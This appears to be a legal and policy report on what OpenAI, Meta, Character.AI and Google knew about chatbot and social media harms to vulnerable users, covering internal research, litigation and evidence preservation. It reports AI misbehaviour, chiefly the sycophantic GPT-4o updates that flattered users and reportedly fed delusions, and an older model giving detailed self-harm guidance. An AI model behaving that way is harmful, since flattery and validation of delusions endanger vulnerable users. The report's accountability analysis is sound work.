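OpenAI's employees were arguing about emotional dependence on chatbots before ChatGPT existed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives the fullest account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*. Some spoke with the company's approval, while others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs.

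In 2020 Replika ran its companions on OpenAI's language model. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Staff debated in memos and on Slack whether to let Replika use the model. Some thought it too risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

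Krueger told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". If the memos match her account, they would show that OpenAI had identified the hazard about five years before the Raines sued. They might also help OpenAI, because the debate ended with a stricter policy. But they concern an older model in another company's app, so they can't show what anyone thought of ChatGPT in 2025.

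The first warning about ChatGPT's new behaviour reached OpenAI's leaders in March 2025, when Sam Altman and others received an influx of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to some of his lieutenants to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, confirmed that the emails "got it on our radar" as behaviour the company hadn't seen before.

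This is unusually good evidence of who was told and when, because it includes the chief executive's name and the month. Altman asked for an investigation, so he almost certainly knew what the emails were about. Readers would need to see the emails themselves to judge how alarming they were. A user delighted with a chatbot is not obviously ill, and OpenAI could say that it treated the messages as a puzzle, which is also how the reporters describe them.

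In the same month, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a study finding that the heaviest users tended to fare worst. The safety researchers wanted ChatGPT to suggest a break to people in very long sessions, according to the *Times* article excerpted in MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

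The colleagues' objection was reasonable, because the study couldn't show that heavy use caused the problems. But a reminder to take a break is easy to add, and OpenAI could have tested it on a random sample of users within weeks. According to the employees, nobody formally rejected the idea, so there may be no document recording a decision. This episode is therefore weaker evidence than a refusal by a named executive, though it is probably more typical of how companies drop ideas.

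### The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025

OpenAI's engineers narrowed many candidate versions of the April update down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tested these on some users in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the replies from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back every day. Daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

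Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check". One member told the reporters that HH had seemed too eager to keep conversations going and had validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway on Friday 25 April, and Altman announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality".

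OpenAI also said that testers had doubts, but that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The employees, however, describe a channel devoted to it that apparently existed before the launch. The channel's creation date and first messages would show which account is right. If staff were discussing sycophancy by name before 25 April, OpenAI's public explanation understated the warning it had received.

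OpenAI also had no formal test for sycophancy, though it was working on one. It had recently listed sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. A plaintiff could use this to argue that a reasonable developer would have measured the problem, which is enough for constructive knowledge. It doesn't suggest wilful blindness, because a company trying to avoid learning about a problem doesn't usually start building a test for it.

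Users complained immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Staff met the next day and traced the flattery to the training, which had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This is firm evidence linking the flattery to a design choice, but it doesn't show whether the flattery injured anyone.

### What OpenAI did after the rollback

HH was the default for only a few days. OpenAI replaced it with the previous version, GG, which it had released in late March. GG was sycophantic too. Altman called the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying" and blamed its most recent updates, which included GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't return to an earlier version because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

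GG probably matters more than HH in most of the lawsuits. Adam Raine died on 11 April, when GG was already out but two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so HH can't have affected him. Anyone harmed between May and July has a further argument, because by then OpenAI had diagnosed the flattery, its chief executive had publicly acknowledged it, and the company had chosen to keep a version that still had the problem.

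OpenAI could answer that "annoying" doesn't mean dangerous. Users were mocking the chatbot for praising a plan to open a "soggy cereal cafe", which is far less serious than causing a psychotic episode. That answer depends on when Altman's lieutenants followed up on the March emails and reported that flattery was feeding people's delusions. If they did so before the end of April, the company also knew this when it chose GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't date the report, which may be the most important missing document in the OpenAI cases.

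In June Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave staff a presentation on protecting vulnerable users. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. An October update was better at recognising distress. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two models found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

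Some users found GPT-5 cold. According to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October, telling all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT act more like a friend again.

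The memo sets a growth target and is evidence only of a motive. Altman's announcement would be more useful to a state suing for deception, because the state could compare it with that month's internal test results. OpenAI's published tests show a large improvement, but the October model still gave some faulty replies about suicide.

### The people who read flagged chats

The Raines allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that the company never intervened, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. This seems to conflict with Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but the company wasn't yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress.

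Both accounts could be correct. Software can score every message for self-harm and store the result without sending it to a person. In that case, OpenAI had data indicating that Adam was in danger, but no employee knew. A court might still find that the company had constructive knowledge, because checking its own flags would have been an obvious precaution. Wilful blindness would require that someone suspected what the flags would show and chose not to look.

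OpenAI employs people to read users' conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. What these reviewers read at work could count as the company's knowledge. But if they are as overstretched as the article suggests, they will have seen only a small share of the conversations. Requests for more reviewers, and the replies, would be useful evidence, because an executive who turned down such a request would have known that flagged conversations were going unread.

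In September 2025, OpenAI said publicly that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). That reason is defensible, since people might stop confiding in a chatbot that could send police to their homes. But it doesn't explain why nobody contacted a parent, which OpenAI later made possible for teenagers' accounts.

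After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Neither that admission nor the reporting shows when staff first measured the problem. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT safety summaries that carry warning signs forward, so that it can recognise risks that only become clear over time. In the company's tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. Since the fix apparently did little to reduce quality, a plaintiff would ask when somebody first proposed it.

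### Shortened testing and OpenAI's defence

Families suing OpenAI also allege that it shortened safety testing of the original GPT-4o to release the model sooner, over the objections of its own safety team. The model launched in May 2024, almost a year before the HH update. Settling the matter would require the testing plan from before OpenAI fixed the launch date, the plan it followed and the launch review. Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, so what OpenAI left out also matters. Dropping tests of long conversations would be far more serious than dropping a second round of maths tests.

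OpenAI says that the Raines' original complaint included "selective portions of his chats that require more context", and that its own response includes difficult facts about Adam's mental health and circumstances. Meta makes a similar objection about selection, but OpenAI's is easier to test because a jury can read the conversations in full. However, OpenAI's defence is mainly about what caused Adam's death. The full chats might show that ChatGPT was more careful with him than the extracts suggest, but they can't show what OpenAI's staff knew.

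Little that has come out in court since then fills the gap. Greg Brockman's diary entries, from Elon Musk's lawsuit, are about profit. The Florida Attorney General quotes an April 2026 *New Yorker* article in which an unnamed board member calls Altman "unconstrained by truth". That is an opinion about his character, not evidence that he knew of a particular danger. The state also alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT, but gives no source for the number. The number would be much more damaging if it came from OpenAI's own estimates.

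Florida's complaint reproduces posts in which OpenAI assures parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. It gives the date the state's lawyers viewed them, 1 June 2026, but not when OpenAI published them. To prove deception, the state needs to compare each post with what the company's tests showed at the time. Test results from April 2025 would be weak evidence that a promise made a year later was deceptive, because OpenAI had changed the model by then.

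### The answers so far

In the table, "documented" means the answer is based on a dated or signed record quoted in public, or on a statement by the company or one of its executives. "Alleged" covers claims in lawsuits and accounts by employees that no such record or statement confirms. For Meta, the hazard is romantic or sexual conversation with teenagers; for Character.AI and Google, it is harm to young or vulnerable users; and for OpenAI, it is sycophancy towards vulnerable users.

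| Question | Meta | Character.AI | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the hazard identified? | Documented: Clegg's email | Alleged: the founders knew why Google held back their chatbot | Documented: DeepMind paper, April 2024 | Documented for sycophancy; alleged for the danger to vulnerable users, in the 2020 memos |
| Was it seen in users? | Unknown | Documented: one complaint to the help centre, March 2025 | Unknown | Documented: emails from users, March 2025 |
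| Did evidence tie it to the product? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Documented for the flattery; alleged for the injuries |
| Who with authority was told, and when? | Documented: Zuckerberg, by February 2024, on Meta's own reading of the emails | Unknown | Unknown: Google declined to say | Documented: Altman and Kwon, March 2025 |
| What fix was available, and what was decided? | Documented: leaders refused parental controls by March 2024; alleged: Zuckerberg made the decision | Documented: limits on under-18s, October 2025; unknown: anything earlier | Unknown: Google declined to say whether it reviewed Character.AI's safety | Documented: launched HH despite testers' doubts; alleged: set aside break reminders and shortened earlier tests |
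| What was the public told meanwhile? | Documented: in August 2025, that its policies banned sexualised content about children; unknown: early 2024 | Documented: in December 2025, that it had always prioritised safety | Documented: that the two companies were unrelated | Documented: on 25 April 2025, that the update had improved ChatGPT's personality |

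## When research was stopped or never done

Some answers still marked unknown for Meta, Google and Character.AI may be in unreleased files. Others may not exist, because the company never did the research.

A missing study can be evidence, but only if there was good reason to expect one. If a companion developer ran hundreds of A/B tests on return rates and none on loneliness, it could have studied loneliness with the same users, staff and tools. The gap is harder to excuse if an employee had proposed the study, users had complained or a competitor had already done similar work.

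Internal records sometimes show staff noticing such a gap. In comments on YouTube slides from September 2021, somebody asked how the company was measuring wellbeing and answered, "we're not?" According to an undated YouTube draft, staff didn't know whether reminders to take a break or go to bed worked, and "haven't looked too deeply". Both documents, which the Tech Oversight Project lists, are good evidence that staff knew what they hadn't measured, but they don't show that anyone had stopped staff from measuring it.

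### Four explanations for a missing study

| What happened | Records that would show it | What it suggests the company knew |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the question | Research plans and launch reviews that never mention it | At most, what reasonable care would have revealed |
| A manager refused the study | The proposal, the budget decision and the reason given | That the question existed; possibly wilful blindness |
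| The company stopped the study after early results | The original plan, the early results, the instruction to stop | The early results |
| Staff or lawyers reworded the findings | Successive drafts, tracked changes, lawyers' instructions | The original findings |

A refusal is the hardest of these to interpret because research budgets are limited, and a manager who turns down a study of loneliness may have funded a better one on sleep. The reason for the refusal matters most. A manager who writes "we don't want to have this data" may be showing wilful blindness, but "we can't afford this until next year" is an ordinary business decision. If a company says money was the problem, an investigator can check what else it paid for that quarter.

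When a company stops a study, the original plan is the best guide to its motives. Researchers often decide in advance what would make them stop, such as too few participants or a questionnaire that doesn't work. A reason first given after bad results is much less convincing. If the company has deleted the plan, the data or the cancellation notice, an outside survey firm may still have copies.

Editing can also be legitimate, as when a reviewer tells a researcher to remove a claim that the data don't support. Distinguishing this from concealment requires comparing the drafts with the data. Some of the lawyers' comments may be privileged, but the versions before and after their review can still show what changed.

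### Project Mercury

Meta set up Project Mercury to find out what happened to people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram. Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) describes the project from a court filing by lawyers for US school districts. Reuters dates the project to 2020, while the plaintiffs date it to 2019. Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen and found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta then called off further work, published nothing and dismissed the results internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative".

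Staff allegedly told Nick Clegg that the conclusions were valid. One researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said that the company ended the study because its method was flawed. *Lawsuit* (2025), a LegalReader article, reports his explanation that Mercury was meant to overcome expectation effects, in which people feel better because they expect to. Stone said that Meta began with a pilot to see whether its approach worked, and stopped when it didn't. In his view, the pilot showed only that people who already thought Facebook harmed them felt better after quitting.

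This objection is serious because researchers can't hide from people whether they are using Facebook, so there is no equivalent of the sugar pill in a drug trial. The phrase "existing media narrative" may describe the same problem, if it meant that participants had read that Facebook was harmful and answered accordingly. Another much-quoted line is also weaker evidence than it sounds. An employee asked whether staying silent would make Meta look like the tobacco companies, but the question began "If the results are bad", so the employee may not have seen any results yet.

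Stone's explanation could be checked against Meta's records. The pilot plan should include criteria for failure. If the researchers recorded participants' expectations beforehand, they could check whether people who expected no benefit felt better anyway. If Meta still wanted an answer, the records should also include a proposal for another design, perhaps one that measured sleep as well as mood. If the records contain none of this, Stone's explanation looks like an excuse.

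The accusation about Congress depends on the dates and the wording of the question. *New Smoking Gun Meta Docs, the AI Super PAC Preemption Machine*, a newsletter from the campaign group the Tech Oversight Project, reports that Meta was answering written questions from 2020. A result that arrived after the answer couldn't make it false. The question was also about teenage girls, and nothing Reuters quotes shows that Mercury studied them separately. But Meta was able to measure problems of this sort. The newsletter also reports that in 2018 Meta's researchers surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users and classed 3.1% as severely addicted to social media.

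Meta did not give up this kind of research for good. Reason (2025) describes a much larger experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom were paid to deactivate their accounts. The working paper, published in April 2025, had 27 authors, eight of whom worked for Meta. Reason concludes that the experiment found little evidence of harm, though people who stayed away felt slightly better. The paper's publication is evidence against the idea that Meta suppressed every study of this type, but it doesn't explain why Mercury stayed private for years.

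By Meta's own account, the company took the danger seriously enough to pay for a study, got a first result that suggested harm, and stopped without a reliable answer. Meta would therefore find it difficult to argue that no one had considered whether Facebook could cause depression, although this doesn't show that the company knew it did.

### Research on children in virtual reality

In September 2025 six current and former Meta researchers gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. They alleged that the company had suppressed research into harm, especially to children using its virtual reality headsets. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee.

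Much of the evidence concerns studies that Meta allegedly refused. In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) said she was the first researcher dedicated to children's safety in Meta's virtual reality software, starting in 2022, eight years after the company bought the headset maker Oculus. She said that a lawyer reviewed her work and that she was told not to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing, so she couldn't tell the senators how common the harm was.

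In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) describes a study that Meta allowed and then narrowed. In his survey, 44% of headset users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, a broad category that included rudeness. Harm in virtual reality had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. Meta then removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm from later surveys because, he said, it considered the data too "risky" to have. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) alleges that when he objected, a company lawyer replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it". A document confirming that exchange would be strong evidence of wilful blindness, because Meta had already seen the answers to the questions it dropped.

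In the most disputed episode, in Germany, a mother was being interviewed when her elder son described what had happened to his younger brother, who was under 13 and used a headset. The researchers say they learned of sexual demands made to children and that Meta told them to erase the evidence. Meta neither confirmed nor denied this. It said any deletion would have followed US and European privacy law, which requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

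Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, replied that the mother had consented, that nobody interviewed the child and that the team collected nothing that identified him. Her argument is weaker under European law, which covers information about any identifiable person, whoever supplies it, and so could cover a recording of a family discussing a child. But privacy law would hardly have prevented Meta from keeping an anonymous note that a child had faced sexual demands. The deletion instruction, and any summary that survived it, would show whether Meta ordered the deletion to protect the boy's privacy or to protect itself.

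Meta approved and then dropped Project Horton, Savage's proposed study of how to establish users' real ages. The company said research leaders no longer thought it necessary, because parental controls and a request for users to confirm their birth dates were already in development. Savage says Meta approved the study after releasing the parental controls, so the controls can't have been a new reason to cancel it. The approval form and the controls' release date would show who is right about the controls, though the birth-date request might still have been a reason.

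In its general reply, Meta called the claims "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents. It told Fox News that it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division, on subjects including youth safety and wellbeing. It also said that lawyers advise on research but don't approve studies or edit results.

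The figure of 180 is a response to a claim that the researchers didn't make, and they had carried out many of those studies themselves. As Savage points out, Horton shows that Meta could approve a study and never conduct it, and the total doesn't show what questions the researchers could ask. Meta's claim about its lawyers is more useful because it directly conflicts with the testimony. Sattizahn says that lawyers edited the results of almost every report he published after 2021, which anyone with the drafts could check.

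These witnesses studied headsets, but the same company makes AI companions. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, ten senators cited a document showing that Meta had surveyed parents about children's use of generative AI as early as December 2023, and that the parents wanted more controls (U.S. Senate, 2025). By March 2024, according to the employees' messages in New Mexico's case, Meta's leaders had refused parental controls for its chatbots. The senators also asked for every proposal to study minors that Meta had rejected under its review procedure for sensitive subjects, with the reasons and the names of the people who decided. A similar request to a companion developer would do more to explain its missing research than a request for completed studies.

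### Why a company might prefer not to know

Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a feature already in use makes teenagers dependent. If it does, and the company leaves it alone, future claims will cost $50 million. A study costs $1 million and a redesign $10 million, so fixing a harmful feature saves $40 million. A one-in-five chance of that saving is worth $8 million on average, or $7 million after paying for the study.

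But the study might also give past users the proof of causation that they lack. If that adds $60 million in claims, the average result changes from a saving of $7 million to a loss of $5 million. The company is then better off not doing the study, although its users are worse off. This problem is much smaller before launch, when there are no past users who could sue.

Several of the claims against developers don't require proof of actual knowledge, so not knowing about harm protects them less. It still helps them dispute causation, because families can rarely run the experiments needed to test it. It also helps where the law requires actual knowledge, as the federal children's privacy rule often does. *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Arturo Béjar's testimony about Instagram's attitude to users under 13. Meta rejected the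 states' claims.

Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, predicts that records of internal warnings, testing and product decisions will influence the findings of judges and juries. An executive could respond by testing more carefully or by keeping fewer records. But more than half of Meta's $42 billion in penalties came from New Mexico's privacy case, so the whole sum can't be attributed to the company's having studied teenagers.

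### Did companies study less after 2021?

The best evidence that companies limited their own research comes from Meta. Sattizahn says that after Frances Haugen's disclosures, the company restricted research topics, questions and methods, and limited who could read the results. An internal document explaining the changes said Meta had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of researching sensitive subjects. Savage published reports in early 2022 that she doubts she could have published a year later. Meta says the changes were meant to make research accurate and useful for product decisions.

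A senior data analyst at Meta told jurors in Tennessee that the company shouldn't release its user research, because a famous leak had shown how outsiders could misinterpret it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). A company could keep its research private for that reason without doing less of it.

Meta kept researching harm after Haugen's disclosures. Its staff measured problematic use among Instagram's teenagers in August 2022, and that work later became evidence against the company in New Mexico. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* announces a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies that became public through leaks and lawsuits, but a catalogue limited to public studies can't show whether the total rose or fell. Meta ended Mercury before Haugen's disclosures, so its ending isn't evidence of a decline after them. The testimony supports a narrower conclusion,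 that Meta made it harder to ask some questions about harm and to share some of the answers.

There is no comparable evidence about companion developers. OpenAI published its estimates of distress among ChatGPT users two months after the Raines sued the company, so a lawsuit doesn't always stop a company from publishing such findings. But OpenAI released those estimates alongside good news about its latest model. A fairer test would be whether OpenAI publishes a study that finds its current product harmful.

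### Duties to test and report

A legal duty to test would take the choice away from the company. Its competitors would bear the same cost, and a missing study would be a violation without proof of why it was missing. But a company could still test the wrong thing. According to Savage, before Meta lowered the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, it had studied the hardware but not whether the content suited younger children. A useful duty would therefore specify the outcome and the period, such as dependence among users under 18 after three months, and require a comparison group.

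California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. From July 2027, it requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with users in harmful ways. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, and the office will publish data from the reports.

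The number of referrals will be easy to misread. If two services each have 10,000 users in danger, and one refers 9,000 while the other refers 1,000, the worse service will appear to have fewer users in danger. The annual report doesn't have to include the cases a company missed, or anything about dependence. It may be most useful as evidence for its dated description of the company's procedures, which a plaintiff can compare with what staff did.

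*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a wider system for reporting harm after release (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Reports from several companies could reveal a pattern among serious incidents that each company would otherwise dismiss as a single case. Experiments would still be needed to establish cause.

### Access for outside researchers

Outside researchers have less reason to avoid findings that reflect badly on a company, but they depend on the company for data. Sattizahn criticises a data-sharing pilot that Meta announced in January 2024, two days before Zuckerberg testified to the Senate. The Center for Open Science, an outside body, selected the proposals, but Meta kept the right to evaluate each request for data. The data left out the posts and messages that people saw, so researchers could find that heavy users were unhappy but not what had upset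 them.

Academics had more independence in a separate collaboration with Meta, which studied whether removing untrustworthy content changed people's attitudes. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that the lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. But Meta controlled the measuring tools, and the project's evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission".

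The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill co-led by Senator Chris Coons, would create ways to study social media platforms independently. Meta's settlement with the states is another model. Bansal and Hendrix report that it will give an independent auditor access to raw data, staff and internal communications. But the audit reports will apparently be confidential, so parents may never see the results.

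Privacy is a stronger objection for AI companions than for social media, because the evidence consists of intimate conversations. Researchers could work inside a secure system with labels such as "discourages contact with family" instead of the full text. They would also need to check those labels against conversations from consenting users, since the company may have designed its classifier to miss the problem they are studying. Bommasani and colleagues also favour a legal safe harbour for outsiders who test AI systems, which would help researchers who need no private data.

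### When a later fix can be used as evidence

US law already deals with a similar incentive. Companies might hesitate to make repairs if plaintiffs could cite them as admissions of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence therefore bars plaintiffs from using a measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. In federal court, the family of a teenager injured in 2024 couldn't use Character.AI's 2025 ban on open-ended chats for under-18s to prove that the earlier product was defective.

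Rule 407 has limits. A judge may admit evidence of the fix for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness who says the product was already as safe as possible. If the company disputes that a ban was feasible, the family can show that it later introduced one. A fix can also help prove who controlled a product, if that is disputed. The rule covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's injury, so it wouldn't keep OpenAI's April 2025 withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update out of a case about someone injured that June.

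California's rule is narrower. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code bars the use of later fixes to prove negligence or culpable conduct, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it doesn't apply to strict liability claims. A judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases might therefore let jurors consider a later safeguard when deciding whether the design was defective, but tell them to ignore it when deciding whether OpenAI was negligent.

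Neither rule covers a proposal that the company rejected before the injury. Federal courts have also generally treated an investigation after an accident as separate from the repair that follows, so a company's analysis of what was wrong with its chatbot may be admissible even when the changes it then made are not.

### Should the law protect internal studies?

One answer would be to extend similar protection to research done in good faith. Congress did something like this for hospitals in 2005, when it made certain safety information they report to specialist organisations confidential and privileged, though patients can still obtain their medical records. A companion developer might be more willing to study dependence if plaintiffs couldn't use the results against it.

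There is a strong case against shielding internal research from lawsuits. In the New Mexico case, such research was the most important evidence of what Meta knew, and outsiders often have no substitute for it. A patient suing a hospital has a medical record, but a family suing a chatbot developer has one user's conversations and no comparison group. If the company's experiment were shielded, the family might lose the only good evidence that the chatbot caused the harm.

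Companies would also have a reason to label every awkward document a good-faith study. The Meta researchers already accuse the company of using attorney-client privilege to conceal findings, and a new privilege would give lawyers another way to hide them. There is also little reason to think secrecy leads companies to fix their products. Meta's staff did a lot of private research on teenagers before 2021, and the company still left many of the problems in place.

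A limited exchange would be easier to defend. A company could receive protection from punitive damages based on a study if it registered the study in advance, gave the full results to a regulator, published them within six months and acted on what it found. Injured users could still use the results to prove causation and claim compensation. The developer in the invented example would still face the $60 million in claims from past users, so this protection alone wouldn't persuade it to study a feature already in use. That would also require a duty to test.

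## Preserving the records before they disappear

Routine deletion may remove much of the evidence a family needs before they find a lawyer. OpenAI keeps chats marked for deletion for 30 days, according to a statement quoted by News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers, including the New York Times, that is suing the company over copyright. Sewell Setzer's mother sued about eight months after his death, and Adam Raine's parents sued more than four months after his.

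### When the duty to preserve begins

In US civil cases, a company must start preserving relevant records once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. This duty comes from court rulings, and the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic records, leaves it in place without creating a new one. California's Court of Appeal held in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023) that the duty in California begins when a lawsuit is probable, not merely possible.

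A lawyer's letter blaming a chatbot for a death would clearly require the developer to preserve its records, while a complaint that an app is addictive probably wouldn't. A message to customer support from a parent whose child has died is harder to classify, but since the first lawsuits, a developer would struggle to argue that it didn't expect a claim.

The company then issues a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter to the case. Its lawyers identify the employees and systems that have those records and notify the employees, while engineers switch off automatic deletion. The Delaware Courts also advise lawyers to preserve old backups, including the earliest available one, and to document each step until they release the hold. If records still go missing, that documentation is the company's best proof that it tried to keep them.

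Maatman, Donoho and Ryan write in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that ordinary litigation holds can miss data that software generates and deletes automatically. They advise AI companies to build controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product. Without such controls, a chatbot developer may have to choose between keeping everyone's conversations and losing the one needed as evidence.

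### What Rule 37(e) allows

A federal court can act under Rule 37(e) only if the company should have preserved the data, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the data can't be restored or replaced.

If the loss harmed the plaintiffs' case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure that harm. She might let the plaintiffs tell the jury about the loss, or bar the company from making arguments the missing records could have disproved.

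The most severe sanctions require a finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the information; even gross carelessness isn't enough. If the judge makes that finding, he or she may presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, tell jurors that they may or must presume so, or decide the case against the company.

Suppose a developer under a litigation hold forgets to turn off automatic deletion of its reviewers' notes on flagged chats. If the notes also exist in another system, the judge can't impose sanctions under the rule. If they are gone, she might stop the company from arguing that no reviewer ever saw the plaintiff's chats. She could also tell jurors to assume the notes were damaging, but only if somebody let them be deleted to keep them from the plaintiff.

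The high bar dates from 2015. The drafting committee explained in its notes, reproduced by e-Discovery Team, that federal appeals courts had set very different standards and that companies were spending too much on preservation for fear of severe sanctions. An AI companion developer that preserves too much also keeps intimate conversations unnecessarily.

Rule 37(e) doesn't govern the coordinated ChatGPT cases, which are in a California state court with its own rules on lost evidence. It also applies only to records that existed, so it doesn't cover a developer's failure to record which version of its model answered a user.

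### Google's disappearing chats

Google's internal chat system deleted many employees' messages after 24 hours unless somebody turned on a setting called "history". The US Department of Justice (2023) noted that turning it on partway through a conversation saved only the messages that followed. Google let employees under a litigation hold decide which chats to save.

The problem emerged in a lawsuit over Google's app store brought by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. The plaintiffs noticed how few chats Google had handed over and asked why. Judge James Donato heard witnesses and examined documents, including surviving chats in which employees suggested turning history off before discussing something sensitive. In a later order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) repeated the conclusion that Google had "willfully failed to preserve" relevant business communications.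 In December 2023 jurors were told they could infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google, and they found for Epic.

The Justice Department made the same complaint in its case over Google's search business. It argued that Google reasonably anticipated the lawsuit in mid-2019, more than a year before the department filed it, and should have stopped the deletions then. Judge Amit Mehta criticised Google in August 2024 but imposed no sanctions, because they wouldn't have changed his finding that Google had broken the law.

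Staff chats could be just as important in the OpenAI cases. Employees who worried about the April 2025 update reportedly discussed its sycophancy in a Slack channel. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Technical Recommendations for Preserving Industry Documents Disclosed in Litigation* (2021) advises keeping Slack's original JSON export files. These record the sender and time of each message and may include the original text of edited messages, which a printout could lose.

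### Why the transcript is not enough

A transcript shows what a chatbot wrote but not why. Its replies depended on a particular model, the model's hidden instructions and any stored information about the user, and the developer may have changed all of these since. To rerun the conversation, an expert would need the items below, which are only a small part of the records a developer holds.

| What to save | What it adds to the transcript |
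|---|---|
| The model version and the software that ran it | Lets an expert test the model that wrote the reply, not its successor |
| The system prompt and any character description | Shows what the company told the chatbot to do that day |
| The user's stored memory at the time of each reply | Shows what the chatbot "knew" about the user |
| Safety filters, classifiers and their thresholds | Shows whether software missed a warning sign or a filter was off |
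| Random-choice settings and any A/B test group | Shows how variable the replies were and which version the user had |
| Files, search results and other material the model received | Supplies context that may not appear on the user's screen |
| Age, parental control and notification settings | Shows which protections applied |
| A log linking each reply to all of the above | Makes it possible to match the right versions to the conversation |

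With these items, an expert can test how often a chatbot gives a similar reply and what changes that rate. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get different answers. Suppose a chatbot discouraged a teenager from talking to his mother. The expert reruns the exchange 1,000 times with the original settings and gets a similar reply 120 times. She gets it ten times with the memory removed, and 115 times with the memory restored but an earlier system prompt.

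These results suggest that the memory feature caused most of the bad replies and the new system prompt caused few, if any. They also show that a version without memory would have been safer in this respect. The transcript alone couldn't have shown this. The company might use the same method in its defence, for example to show that a reply was a one-in-10,000 accident.

A rerun can test a single reply, but not a relationship that lasted for months, because a different reply on the first day might have led the user to write something different on the second. It also can't show what anyone at the company knew.

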